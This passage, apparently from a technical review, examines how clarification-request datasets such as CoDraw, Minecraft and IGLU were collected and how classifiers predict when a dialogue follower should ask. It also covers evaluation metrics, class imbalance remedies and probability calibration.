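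Bhattacharya and Di Eugenio list request rates for several corpora. CoDraw's 11.36% stands out mostly because it is a share of the drawer's messages, while most of the other rates are shares of everybody's turns. Counted over both players' messages, CoDraw's rate is about 6%. The rate is 5.8% in the paper-airplane recordings, between 6.5% and 6.8% in the virtual-building recordings, and about 6% for Minecraft's instruction-level questions. Everyday conversation in the British National Corpus has under 3%. The 11.36% is still the right figure for a predictor, which decides only on the drawer's turns.

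### Asking people to ask

Spontaneous conversations are slow to collect because two people must be online together. The organizers of IGLU, a competition for building agents in a Minecraft-like world, began with games in which annotators took turns and didn't have to be online at the same time. These produced 127 finished games and only 126 clarifying questions (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024, *IDAT*).

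*Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the procedure, simplified to a single turn. One annotator builds freely for a minute and writes an instruction describing what they did. A second annotator reads the instruction and carries it out if it is clear. If it isn't, they write a question, which nobody answers. For the instruction "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally", the second annotator asked "Which color blocks?"

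This produced 8,136 instructions, of which annotators marked 1,056 (13%) as unclear. That share is close to CoDraw's 11%, but the annotators faced a different decision. A CoDraw drawer can place a tree and ask about its size in the same turn, but an IGLU annotator must either build or ask, and asking ends the job. Asking may also be easier, since typing a sentence can take less time than building. The organizers rejected "unclear" labels that came without a question and blocked people who kept submitting similar ones, so they evidently expected some annotators to take shortcuts.

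The instructions differ too. Unlike a CoDraw teller, an IGLU writer can't supply a missing detail later, and so has more reason to be complete. (Whether the writers were in fact more careful is another matter.)

In 2022, Gao and colleagues collected 53,000 questions about household tasks. According to Madureira and Schlangen, each annotator watched a video of the task, wrote a question that seemed helpful and then answered it. The annotators never had to do the task themselves, and they already knew the answers to their questions.

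### Computed and machine-written requests

In synthetic data, no person asks the questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses SIMMC 2.1, a set of shopping dialogues in which a customer may refer to one of several items on view. It turns these dialogues into 11,082 training episodes in which an assistant must identify the right item. A program with access to the answer works out how many questions the assistant needs. The program repeatedly asks about whichever attribute, such as brand or price, best divides the remaining items, until only one is left.

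About two-thirds of the episodes need no question, and only 162 need three. To balance the numbers, Khebour and Krishnaswamy made 18,600 more episodes, each by keeping a real dialogue, removing some of the possible items and choosing a new target. This brought the number of episodes that need three questions to 7,405, equal to the number that need none. They invented no wording, and a simple text classifier had difficulty telling the new episodes from the originals.

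The labels are exact, but "ask" now means that more than one item still fits, not that a shop assistant would have asked. Even in the original episodes, the target is partly artificial. When the customer's reference was ambiguous, the later dialogue settled on one item in only 48% of cases. Khebour and Krishnaswamy took the first of two remaining items in 29% of cases and picked one at random in the other 23%. The dialogues are not fully spontaneous either. Gella and colleagues point out that in SIMMC 2.0, on which version 2.1 builds, the course of each conversation was simulated first and people then reworded it.

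A language model can also write the whole conversation. *SpeakRL* (2025) introduces SpeakER, a set of about 25,000 training dialogues written by Claude Sonnet 4. Every user goal is ambiguous by design, and the agent can't achieve it without asking. In the positive examples the agent asks the necessary questions and succeeds, while in the negative examples it has the same goals but doesn't ask, and fails. A model trained on these dialogues can learn that not asking leads to failure, but it has much less chance to learn that some requests are clear enough to carry out immediately, because none of the goals are.

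| Data | How the requests arose | Size | Share of requests | Did the asker have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDraw | Spontaneous | 9,993 games | 11.4% of drawer messages | Yes |
| Minecraft | Spontaneous | 509 games | 18.6% of builder messages (instruction-level only) | Yes |
| TEACh | Spontaneous | 3,047 sessions | About 4% of Follower messages | Yes |
| ClarVis | Spontaneous | 29 conversations | 6.4% of all turns | Yes, partly through an assistant |
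| IGLU, single-turn | Solicited | 8,136 instructions | 13.0% of instructions | Only if they did not ask |
| SIMMC episodes | Computed | 11,082, plus 18,600 synthetic | About 33% of the original episodes need a question | No human asker |
| SpeakER | Written by a language model | About 25,000 dialogues | Every goal needs a question | No human asker |

Solicited and synthetic data are cheaper to expand, and researchers can choose how many examples of asking they get. But these data lack most of what made the original decision difficult. Someone who asked spontaneously had to weigh their partner's patience and the chance of fixing a mistake later, and then live with the result.

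Spontaneous data is also limited by how well it can be labeled. For *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 11.5 hours of speech from pairs playing the puzzle game Portal 2, in which both players act and neither has a fixed role. They labeled 176 utterances by hand and had GPT-4o label all 24,500. People agreed with one another about whether an utterance had communicated successfully at a kappa of 0.68, but GPT-4o agreed with them at only 0.48. Counts of clarification requests based on such automatic labels would be unreliable.

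### Turns without a question

In the spontaneous corpora, "did not ask" means only that the follower did something else. The instruction may have been clear, or the follower may have guessed, missed the problem or decided that a question wasn't worth the trouble.

Builders in the Minecraft games often guessed instead of asking. Madge and colleagues examined 100 games in which experts had marked ambiguous references, and builders hardly ever asked about these. Many were harmless, as when an architect typed "that's perfect" without making clear what "that" meant. Others caused trouble later. In one game, the architect wrote "now the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead without asking and then had to redo much of the work. A predictor trained on that turn would learn that no question was needed.

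Some questions also come late. In the second CoDraw annotation, only 80% of the requests stemmed from a problem in the teller's previous message. If a drawer waits two rounds before asking about a tree, the turn in which the teller described it badly is labeled "did not ask".

Players' habits also affect how often they ask for clarification. The five most active of CoDraw's 616 players completed about 27% of all finished tasks, while the median player completed three. Experienced tellers probably learn to specify the type of tree, and experienced drawers probably guess better. The public data do not identify the players, so Madureira and Schlangen could not tell whether a game had no requests because the teller was clear or because the drawer never asks.

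IGLU has an advantage here because someone judged each of its 7,080 "clear" instructions to be clear. Usually only one person judged each instruction, though, and Mohanty and colleagues found no more than fair agreement when they had 100 instructions checked again.

A turn without a question is therefore weak evidence about an instruction's clarification potential. It is better evidence about whether one follower needed to ask, although a follower can feel that need and say nothing. Madureira and Schlangen suggest showing annotators several possible requests for the same turn and having them mark the acceptable ones. A turn could then count as a reasonable place to ask even if the original drawer had just typed "ok".

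## Classifiers that predict, turn by turn, whether to ask

For all their flaws, labels like these are what a when-to-ask predictor has to learn from. Madureira and Schlangen trained one on their CoDraw annotation in 2023. In their version of the task, the decision comes straight after a message from the teller. The drawer must either signal that the next instruction can come or ask about one already given. The model computes the probability that the drawer asks:

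P(ask) = f(s, c, u)

Here u is the teller's latest message, c is the conversation before it, and s is the canvas at the end of the round, which already includes whatever the drawer did in response to u. The inputs leave out the drawer's palette, although it determines whether "the tree" could mean more than one thing. Madureira and Schlangen tried adding the palette in early experiments, but it did not improve the results.

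### From a scene and a conversation to a probability

The function f is a small neural network on top of two larger ones that other researchers had already trained.

1. A sentence encoder turns the teller's latest message into a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The same encoder does this for the earlier conversation, up to its last 200 words and punctuation marks. Markers show which player typed each message and when the teller peeked.
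3. ResNet101, an image-recognition network, turns a picture of the canvas into 2,048 numbers.
4. Three small layers shrink each list to 128 numbers, and the model joins the results into one list of 384.
5. Two more layers reduce this list to a single number, z, and the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve as in the expected-regret model, converts z into a probability.

A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of −2 gives 0.12, which is close to how often drawers ask overall.

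Training adjusts only the roughly 558,000 parameters in steps 4 and 5 and leaves the encoders unchanged, so it takes just three or four minutes on one graphics card. But this also means that each encoder summarizes its input without any information from the other inputs, so the network has no direct way to match the word "tree" in a message to a particular tree on the canvas.

### Predicting a request and recognizing one

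Madureira and Schlangen compared the network with logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability. One version received only the length of the teller's message and the words in it. The other received the same encoder outputs as the network. They also trained all three methods to recognize a request after the drawer has made it, and for this they added the drawer's message to the input. (The simplest version then used only that message's length and whether it contained a word from a hand-made list.) These are the scores on the test games:

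| Method | When to ask: AP | When to ask: macro F1 | Recognizing a request: AP | Recognizing a request: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | 0.503 | 0.113 | 0.503 |
| Logistic regression, simple features | 0.195 | 0.518 | 0.687 | 0.855 |
| Logistic regression, encoder outputs | 0.287 | 0.576 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Neural network | 0.347 | 0.645 | 0.988 | 0.968 |

The network predicts when to ask with an AP of 0.347, about three times that of a random ordering and 0.06 above logistic regression on the same inputs. The example ranking used earlier to explain AP, with 11 requests among 100 turns, has about the same AP as the network. Half of its top ten turns are real requests, but an agent using this ranking would have to ask at 50 turns to catch nine of the 11 requests.

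Recognizing a request is close to solved. Memorization of common questions doesn't explain this, since only about 15% of the requests in the test games also appear word for word in the training games. The model depends on seeing the drawer's message. When Madureira and Schlangen removed it from the recognition model's input, AP on the validation games (used to choose between versions of the model) fell from 0.991 to 0.339, slightly below the 0.399 that the when-to-ask model reached on the same games. The network can clearly learn what a request looks like, but its input contains much weaker signs that one is coming.

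### What the CoDraw model relies on

To find out where those signs are, Madureira and Schlangen retrained the when-to-ask model with parts of the input removed, a method called ablation. If AP falls a lot without some part, that part gave the model information it could not get from the others. They ran these tests on the validation games.

| Input removed | AP | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.399 | |
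| Canvas | 0.367 | −0.032 |
| Teller's latest message | 0.349 | −0.050 |
| Whole earlier conversation | 0.290 | −0.109 |
| Teller's earlier messages only | 0.398 | −0.001 |
| Drawer's earlier messages only | 0.312 | −0.087 |

Removing the drawer's earlier messages lowers the model's score by 0.087, most of the drop from removing all the earlier conversation, even though these messages are mostly "ok", "done" and previous questions. Removing the latest message lowers the score by 0.050, and removing the teller's earlier messages barely changes it. If the model were looking for gaps in the instructions, the latest message should matter most, since that is usually where the problem is. The teller's earlier messages should matter too, because a detail missing from one of them may still be open.

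Madureira and Schlangen conclude that the model is probably using patterns in the drawer's behavior. A separate check makes this more plausible. They used logistic regression to predict, from the encoder's summary of the conversation just before the teller's peek, whether the drawer had asked anything so far. This reached an AP of 0.91, so the summary contains a fairly clear record of whether this drawer asks questions. That record is useful because most games have no requests, but in the games that have any, requests make up 24% of the drawer's messages.

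The drawer's habits are only one possible explanation. If a drawer asked something in the previous round, the teller's latest message is probably an answer, which gives the model information about the state of the conversation. Several questions in a row may also mean that the teller is vague, in which case the drawer's messages would indirectly signal gaps in the instructions. The ablation can't separate this from habit.

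The smaller differences in the table are also less certain than they look. Madureira and Schlangen chose the network's settings after 111 trial runs with the full input, reused them for the ablations, and reported one run of the final model. The full model's AP differs by 0.052 between the validation and test games, which is more than the effect of removing the canvas. That effect may be small because the canvas doesn't matter much or because, as they suspect, an off-the-shelf image network is poorly suited to clip art.

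A predictor that relies on the asker's habits would be a problem in a real agent, because the earlier messages would be the agent's own. If the agent had not asked anything so far, the predictor would treat it like a drawer who doesn't ask, and the agent might stay silent for the rest of the game even if the instructions got worse.

### A builder that matches words to blocks

Shi and colleagues had worked on the same decision a year earlier, in Minecraft. Their network keeps a separate list of numbers for every word and every cell of the building area, instead of reducing the scene to one list before combining it with the text. The word lists and cell lists affect each other.

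The building area is 11 by 9 by 11 cells, or 1,089 in total. The network starts with eight numbers for each cell. Seven record whether the cell is empty or which of six colors its block has, and the eighth records whether any of the builder's last five actions changed the cell. Three layers of 3D convolution then combine each cell's numbers with those of the cells around it. The network also takes up to 100 words of dialogue, with each speaker labeled "architect" or "builder", and turns each word into a list of numbers.

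The two sides meet through an operation called attention. For a given word, the network computes a score s for every cell, which expresses how well the two match. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of cell j = e^(s_j) / (sum of e^(s_k) over all cells k)

Then it averages the cells' numbers using these weights and adds the result to its information about the word. This is cross-attention, because the word comes from the text and the cells from the grid. The network does the same in the other direction, from cells to words. It alternates these steps with self-attention, in which words attend to other words and cells to other cells. A mask excludes cells where no block could go, since a new block must touch the ground or another block.

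In principle, cross-attention lets the network detect an ambiguous reference. Suppose the architect mentions "the red one" and there are only three cells to consider. If one cell contains a red block and the scores are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If two cells contain red blocks and the scores are 2, 2 and 0, the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The second pattern is a sign that the words fit two blocks equally well. But training doesn't force the network to use this pattern, since the only label is what the human builder did next.

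For the final decision, the network averages the numbers for all the words and computes the probabilities that the builder will next build, ask for clarification, or say something else. In the version that builds, the same network also outputs a color and a cell for each block.

Shi and colleagues' design works well for building. Its predicted actions matched the human builder's with an F1 of 0.35, against 0.16 for the best earlier network trained on the same data. It was less successful at predicting when to ask. Its predictions were correct in 80% of 2,145 test cases, but always predicting "build" would have been correct in 75%. It identified 64% of the cases in which the builder had asked.

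Attention to the blocks may still help a model decide when to ask. Shi and colleagues did not test the decision without the grid, so its contribution is unknown. The categories also make the task harder, because "What's next?" counts as asking and "like that?" does not. An empty or finished structure may be a good clue that "What's next?" is coming, but it has little to do with whether an instruction was clear.

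### The IGLU classifiers

The 2022 IGLU competition set a simpler test, in which the classifier gets one instruction and one starting arrangement of blocks, with no earlier conversation. It has to predict whether a human annotator marked the instruction as unclear. Mohanty and colleagues (2024) report 6,843 instructions for training and 1,293 for testing, and 164 of the test instructions are unclear.

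*Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes three classifiers. The simplest is BERT, a language model from 2018, with an added layer that labels the instruction clear or unclear. It receives no information about the blocks.

The second adapts the Minecraft builder. In *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions*, Shi, Ramos and colleagues (2023) replaced the builder's word encoder with BERT and its three-way choice with a single probability of asking. Their model placed third on the competition's leaderboard.

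The third classifier is the BERT model again, with the blocks described in words. A program counts the blocks and puts a description before the instruction. The description starts with text such as "There are 4 levels. There are 15 different blocks." and then lists the number of blocks of each color on each level.

| Classifier | What it receives | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "clear" | Nothing | 0.466 |
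| BERT | Instruction | 0.732 |
| Cross-attention network | Instruction and block grid | 0.757 |
| BERT with description | Instruction and blocks in words | 0.761 |
| Best competition entry | Varied by team | 0.766 |

The 2023 paper labels its scores only "F-1", but AIcrowd's *NLP Task*, the competition's official page, specifies the macro average. The 2024 account of the data also specifies the macro average and gives 0.76 as the mean of the top three teams, which matches the individual scores. The F1 for unclear instructions alone must be considerably lower. For example, a classifier that flags 164 instructions and is right about 95 of them has an F1 of 0.58 for "unclear", 0.94 for "clear" and 0.76 for their average. About four in ten of its questions would be unnecessary, and it would miss a similar share of the unclear instructions.

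These classifiers have no earlier messages from which to learn anyone's habits, so BERT's score of 0.732 from the instruction alone is better evidence than the CoDraw result that a model can learn to spot gaps. The score can't be compared directly with the CoDraw network's macro F1 of 0.645, because the two tests differ too much. Many of the gaps are visible in the wording. For example, "Built yellow blocks across the north" doesn't give the number of blocks, and the annotator asked how many.

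Other gaps appear only when someone compares the instruction with the blocks. One instruction was to destroy "the 3 stacked red blocks on the east side", where there were four. A description that lists four red blocks could help a classifier detect the mismatch. But describing the blocks in words raised macro F1 by only 0.029, and adding them as a grid raised it by 0.025. The difference between the two is too small to mean much, because the test set has only 164 unclear instructions, and recognizing four or five more of them would raise macro F1 by about 0.01.

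Describing the grid in a sentence of text therefore worked at least as well as processing it with a specialized network, and most of the successful teams used such a sentence. Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023) report in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* that the winners generally combined a language model with a representation of the blocks, either in words or as a grid. Several also created extra training examples by swapping synonyms or colors, and some trained first on other Minecraft dialogues. Nineteen teams beat the BERT baseline, but none by more than 0.034.

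The competition's rules may explain part of this ceiling. The organizers did not think small improvements in F1 were worth the effort, so they grouped the scores into bands. Every score from 0.75 up to 0.85 counted as 0.75, and the teams within a band competed on a second task, picking the right question from a list. The seven teams on the leaderboard that Shi, Ramos and colleagues reproduce all scored between 0.751 and 0.766. Some of them may have been able to do better but had no reason to try, because a score of 0.80 would have counted the same.

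### Tests since 2023

All these results are from 2022 and 2023, and their language models are tiny by 2026 standards. Mohanty and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini might do better. Madureira and Schlangen returned to CoDraw that year with Transformers, the type of network that language models use. No model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on any of the three test sets.

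The closest later work is the 2025 study by Madge and colleagues, who used the Minecraft games to compare language models with human builders. They prompted the models rather than training a classifier. They gave each model the conversation up to a certain point and the positions of the blocks, and told it to include a question if the instruction might be unclear. The model then replied with the blocks to add or remove and any question.

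Models that reason before answering asked more often. Llama 2 asked 276 questions when prompted normally, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when also shown an example of this. DeepSeek-R1, a small reasoning model, asked 354. But Llama 3.3, a larger model, asked the most (383), so reasoning may not be the only cause.

These counts can't be converted to AP or F1 because Madge and colleagues tested the models only at points where a builder had asked a question or experts had marked an ambiguous reference. A model that asked at every turn would have scored very well, since the test included no clear instructions, where asking would have been wrong.

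In the study, the models and the builders tended to ask about different things. The builders often asked about missing details of the task, such as which way a row should run, while the models asked about ambiguous references more often than the builders did. Of 16 references by the architect that could mean more than one thing in the block world, the human builders asked about none and Llama 3.3 asked about five. When the architect wanted a tower on "the red end" of a row, for instance, the model asked which end that was.

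This was a reasonable question, but the human builder had not asked it, so it would count as an error on a test like those for CoDraw and Minecraft.

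## What the rarity of clarification requests does to training and scores

Clarification requests make up only 8% to 13% of the examples in each of CoDraw, Minecraft and IGLU. Mohanty and colleagues give this class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than the other, as a reason why predicting when to ask is hard. The imbalance does make the scores harder to interpret, but it explains less of the difficulty than one might expect.

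### A model that never asks

The CoDraw test games contain 7,721 turns, and drawers made a request at about 871 of them. A model that never asks is therefore right at the other 6,850 turns, an accuracy of 88.7%. Its F1 for asking is 0 because it finds no requests. Its F1 for not asking is 0.94, from a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.887. Its macro-average F1 is the mean of the two, 0.47.

A model that never asks for clarification gets a macro F1 of 0.47 on this test, and random guessing does slightly better, at 0.503. A score of 0.47 is therefore no evidence of skill at predicting when to ask, and the CoDraw network's 0.645 is less impressive than it looks.

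One trained model behaved exactly this way. In 2024, Madureira and Schlangen gave a predictor the drawer's palette but no dialogue. Its F1 for asking was 0.000 and its macro F1 was 0.470. Its AP was 0.138, a little above random, so it had learned something about which palettes lead to questions, but never enough to make it ask.

The training penalty explains why a model may never ask. A model with no useful information gets the lowest average penalty by giving every turn a probability of 0.113, the share of turns with a request in the training games. Its average penalty is then about 0.35 per turn, compared with 0.69 if it gave every turn a probability of 0.5. A weak clue might raise the probability to 0.2 or 0.3 at some turns. These probabilities may all be correct, but if the model asks only when the probability is above 0.5, it asks nothing for the whole game.

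### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is an older and more popular measure that, like average precision, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The false positive rate is the share of turns without a request at which the model asks anyway. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, however rare the requests are.

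The ROC curve does reveal when a model gives every turn the same probability, since the area under the curve is then 0.5. But it makes models that have learned a little and ask many unnecessary questions look better than they are. Suppose a predictor finds 60% of the CoDraw requests with a false positive rate of 10%, which looks respectable on a ROC plot. On the 6,850 turns without a request, it would ask 685 unnecessary questions, against 523 that match a real request, so its precision is 43%. If the test set had as many requests as other turns, the same point on the ROC curve would mean a precision of 86%.

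A precision-recall curve plots precision directly, so it shows this drop. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases, a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4. With 10 positive cases, precision is 0.6. With five, it falls to 0.33, although accuracy stays at 0.6 and the point on the ROC curve doesn't move. Madureira and Schlangen cite this work as their reason for reporting AP, which summarizes the precision-recall curve.

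In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally the better measure for imbalanced data. They show that it can unduly favor improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. In CoDraw, a model that got better at predicting drawers who ask a lot could gain more AP than one that got better at predicting drawers who seldom ask. AP is still the more useful measure for judging how many of an agent's questions would be unnecessary.

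### Counting the Minecraft predictions

The Minecraft predictor of Shi and colleagues had an overall accuracy of 80% and found 64% of the builders' requests. Neither figure is its precision. They published the results as percentages of each type of turn, and multiplying these by the number of turns gives the counts:

| What the builder did | Model predicts "build" | Model predicts "ask" | Model predicts "other" | Total |
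|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 1,516 | 70 | 30 | 1,616 |
| Asked for clarification | 36 | 104 | 23 | 163 |
| Said something else | 131 | 135 | 100 | 366 |
| Total | 1,683 | 309 | 153 | 2,145 |

The model predicted "ask" at 309 turns, and the builder had asked for clarification at 104 of them, a precision of 34%. Its F1 for asking is 0.44.

This is well above chance, since only 7.6% of the test cases are requests. Most of the errors are also mild. In 135 of the 205 wrong "ask" predictions, the builder did say something, such as "ready?" or "like that?", and a question would not have interrupted any building. Leaving out those turns raises precision to 60%. The model seems fairly good at predicting when a builder will type something, but much worse at predicting what kind of message it will be.

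### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

The best-known results for the three corpora are an AP of 0.35 for CoDraw, an accuracy of 0.64 on the "ask" cases for Minecraft and an F1 of 0.76 for IGLU. Madureira and Schlangen list scores like these together to make the point that models do not do well anywhere. That is fair, but it would be a mistake to conclude that IGLU is nearly solved and CoDraw is the hardest. The three numbers measure different things, and a useless model gets a different score on each:

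| Corpus | Score | Measure | Share of requests in test | Never asking | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDraw | 0.35 | Average precision | 11.3% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Minecraft | 0.64 | Recall for "ask" | 7.6% | 0 | 1 |
| IGLU | 0.76 | Macro F1 | 12.7% | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Madureira and Schlangen describe the IGLU score as a weighted F1, but the competition used the macro average. The difference matters because, on the test set that Mohanty and colleagues describe, a classifier that never asks would have a weighted F1 of 0.81, higher than the winner's score.

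Converting every score to the F1 for asking would help a little. That F1 is 0.44 for Minecraft, probably near 0.6 for the best IGLU entries, and 0.35 for a 2024 CoDraw model that had about the same macro F1 as the original network. But precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how common requests are. If requests were as common in Minecraft as they are in CoDraw, the Minecraft model's precision would rise from 34% to 44% with the same recall and false positive rate.

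The tasks also differ, including in what counts as asking. A fair comparison would need one model, one definition of a request and one measure for all three.

### Changing the training data

About 7,000 of CoDraw's 62,067 training turns contain a clarification request. Two of the standard remedies for this kind of imbalance change which examples the model learns from.

Down-sampling keeps all the requests and a random selection of the other turns, usually an equal number. In CoDraw this would leave about 14,000 turns and discard 48,000, more than three-quarters of the data. Discarding these 48,000 turns can do harm because they contain information about when people don't ask. The risk is greatest with a small corpus such as Minecraft, which has only 437 requests for training.

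Up-sampling keeps every turn and repeats randomly drawn clarification requests until they are as numerous as the other turns. Each CoDraw request would appear about eight times. The repetition adds no new information, and the model may memorize the repeated examples.

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) is meant to avoid this memorization. It takes a rare example and one of its nearest neighbors with the same label, both represented as lists of numbers, and creates a new example on the line between them. This makes sense for measurements such as age or tumor size, but a point halfway between two instructions may not correspond to any sentence, so its meaning is less clear.

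Shi and colleagues sampled their Minecraft training data so that building, asking and other remarks each made up a third of the cases. In the test set, 7.6% of cases were requests for clarification. This difference may be one reason the model predicted "ask" almost twice as often as builders asked. It can't be the only reason, because the sampling also made "other" more common in training, yet the model predicted that label less than half as often as it occurred.

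### Weighting the loss

Another remedy leaves the data alone and makes mistakes on the rare label more expensive. If y is 1 when the drawer asked and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's probability of asking, the weighted penalty for one turn is:

penalty = −[w × y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

With w = 1 this is the ordinary penalty. For CoDraw, Madureira and Schlangen searched for the weight between 1 and 10 that gave the highest AP and chose about 2.6. With that weight, if the model gives a probability of 0.1 and the drawer asks, the penalty rises from 2.3 to 6.0. Making the two labels count equally in total would have taken a much higher weight, 7.9.

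Weighting also raises the model's probabilities. A turn with a true probability p should get an output of wp / (wp + 1 − p), so the output for an average CoDraw turn should rise from 0.11 to 0.25. In theory, the CoDraw network's output passes 0.5, and the network asks, when the true probability of a request is above 1 / (1 + w), or about 0.28.

The baseline logistic regression models used fully balanced weights, so their outputs pass 0.5 whenever a request is more likely than average. They would therefore ask far more readily than the network, which may explain part of the gap in macro F1 between the better of them (0.576) and the network (0.645). The gap in AP is more reliable evidence that the network is better.

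### Moving the threshold

The simplest remedy is to train on the data as it is and ask at a lower probability than 0.5. The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If an unnecessary question costs 1 and a missed one costs k, asking is worthwhile when p × k is greater than 1 − p, which means when:

p > 1 / (1 + k)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.25 if a missed question is three times as bad as an unnecessary one, and 0.1 if it is nine times as bad. An agent that might delete files should therefore have a lower threshold than one that draws clip art, even if both use the same predictor.

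Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, compared lowering the threshold with resampling in models that predicted whether an ovarian tumor was malignant. Of the 3,369 patients, 20% had malignant tumors. With a threshold of 0.5 and no correction, the models found only about 30% of the malignant tumors and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.19 had much the same effect as resampling to equal numbers of malignant and benign cases. With either method, the models found 69% to 75% of the malignant tumors and cleared 74% to 78% of the benign ones.

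Moving the threshold can change F1 a great deal, but it can't improve AP because it leaves the order of the turns unchanged. F1 can therefore rise without the ranking getting better. F1 also rose without a better ranking when Madureira and Schlangen added the drawer's actions to the input of their 2024 predictor. F1 for asking rose from 0.349 to 0.404, while AP fell slightly from 0.384 to 0.372.

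### Correcting the probabilities

Choosing a threshold by how bad each kind of error is works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the turns to which it gives a probability of 0.3 contain a request. Resampling makes these probabilities too high, because requests are more common in the resampled training data than in real dialogue.

If the resampling was random, its effect on an ideal model is easy to undo. Let q be the model's output, r the real share of requests and s their share in the resampled training data. The corrected probability p satisfies:

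ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln(r / (1 − r)) − ln(s / (1 − s))

Suppose a CoDraw model trained on equal numbers of both labels gives a probability of 0.8. Here s is 0.5, so the last term is 0.

1. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39.
2. The real share is 0.113, and ln(0.113 / 0.887) is −2.06.
3. The sum is −0.67, which corresponds to odds of about 0.51 to 1.
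4. The corrected probability is 0.51 / 1.51, or about 0.34.

So an "ask" prediction that looks confident has only a one-in-three chance of matching a real request. The same reasoning applies to the balanced Minecraft data, which has three labels. Correcting for the labels' real frequencies would change an output of 0.5 for asking, 0.3 for building and 0.2 for anything else to 0.15, 0.74 and 0.11, and the model would build.

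Van den Goorbergh and colleagues estimated the shift for this correction from the original training data instead of calculating it. Whether estimated or calculated, the shift moves all the outputs by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, so it cannot repair a model that memorized repeated examples or was trained without useful ones. A popular alternative, Platt's scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's outputs. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) warn that it was not designed for this purpose, but find that it may be appropriate if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data.

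### Whether the remedies help

Down-sampling, up-sampling and different loss weights made little difference on CoDraw. Madureira and Schlangen report that the results were similar but don't give separate scores for each attempt, so there may have been small gains or losses.

Medical studies have tested resampling much more thoroughly. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models with and without resampling on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, where the rare outcome made up about 2% to 35% of cases. The area under the ROC curve changed by −0.002 with up-sampling, −0.004 with down-sampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The predicted probabilities got clearly worse. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080.

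*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found SMOTE less harmful than the other studies did. In its tests on models built from many decision trees, SMOTE did little damage to calibration, and its gains in separating the two labels typically outweighed that damage. Down-sampling was also dangerous in these tests, and more so as the imbalance grew. None of this work used dialogue, so it can't show what would happen in CoDraw or Minecraft. But it makes the CoDraw result unsurprising, because resampling adds no information about why a drawer would ask.

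### Is imbalance the cause?

The rarity of clarification requests is not enough to explain the low scores for predicting them. In CoDraw, recognizing a request uses the same 7,721 test turns and 871 positive labels as predicting one, so the imbalance is identical. Yet the network reached an AP of 0.988 on recognition and 0.347 on prediction. For recognition, Madureira and Schlangen kept the settings they had chosen for prediction, including the loss weight. The main difference is that the recognition model also receives the drawer's message.

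Some labels in CoDraw are far rarer and still easier to predict. In their 2024 study, Madureira and Schlangen trained a model to predict which pieces of clip art the drawer would change at each turn. Drawers added or deleted a given piece 3.1% of the time, but the model's AP for predicting this was 0.875. They resized a given piece 0.4% of the time, and the AP was 0.531.

This comparison is less fair, because the model made 28 predictions per turn, one for each piece in the palette, and many were easy because the teller had not mentioned the piece. The model also had more examples to learn from, with roughly 54,000 additions and deletions in the training games. Resizing is a fairer comparison, with about 7,300 examples against 7,000 clarification requests.

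Imbalance still matters when the signal is weak. Compare the invented predictor that found 60% of requests and had a false positive rate of 10% with a much stronger one that finds 98% and has a rate of 0.5%:

| Predictor | Precision if half the turns are requests | Precision if 11.3% are |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | 86% | 43% |
| Strong signal | 99% | 96% |

The rarity of clarification requests lowers the strong predictor's precision by about three percentage points and the weak one's by 43. The imbalance therefore has little effect on a model that recognizes requests, but it halves the precision of a model that must predict them from the instruction and its context. Balancing the training data doesn't recover this loss, because requests are just as rare when the agent has to act.

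The number of requests may matter more than their share. Minecraft has 437 requests for training, and a network might well need more than that to learn what leads a builder to ask. More games with the same share of requests could help there, but resampling could not. CoDraw has 7,000 requests, 16 times as many, so a shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation for that dataset. More likely, the input lacks something that influenced the drawer, or different drawers would have made different choices at the same turn.

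## Whether learning to act helps a model learn when to ask

An overhearer model reads the dialogue but doesn't have to draw. A drawer adding a dog to the canvas must choose one of three sizes, and will probably notice if the teller never mentioned size. Someone who only reads the conversation can easily miss the omission. Instruction clarification requests arise while a follower is choosing an action, so a model trained to choose actions might be better at learning when to ask than one that only reads other people's dialogue.

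Madureira and Schlangen tested this conjecture on CoDraw in their 2024 study. They point to earlier work by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, who found that people in a conversation have an advantage over overhearers in building common ground. They distinguish four kinds of agent:

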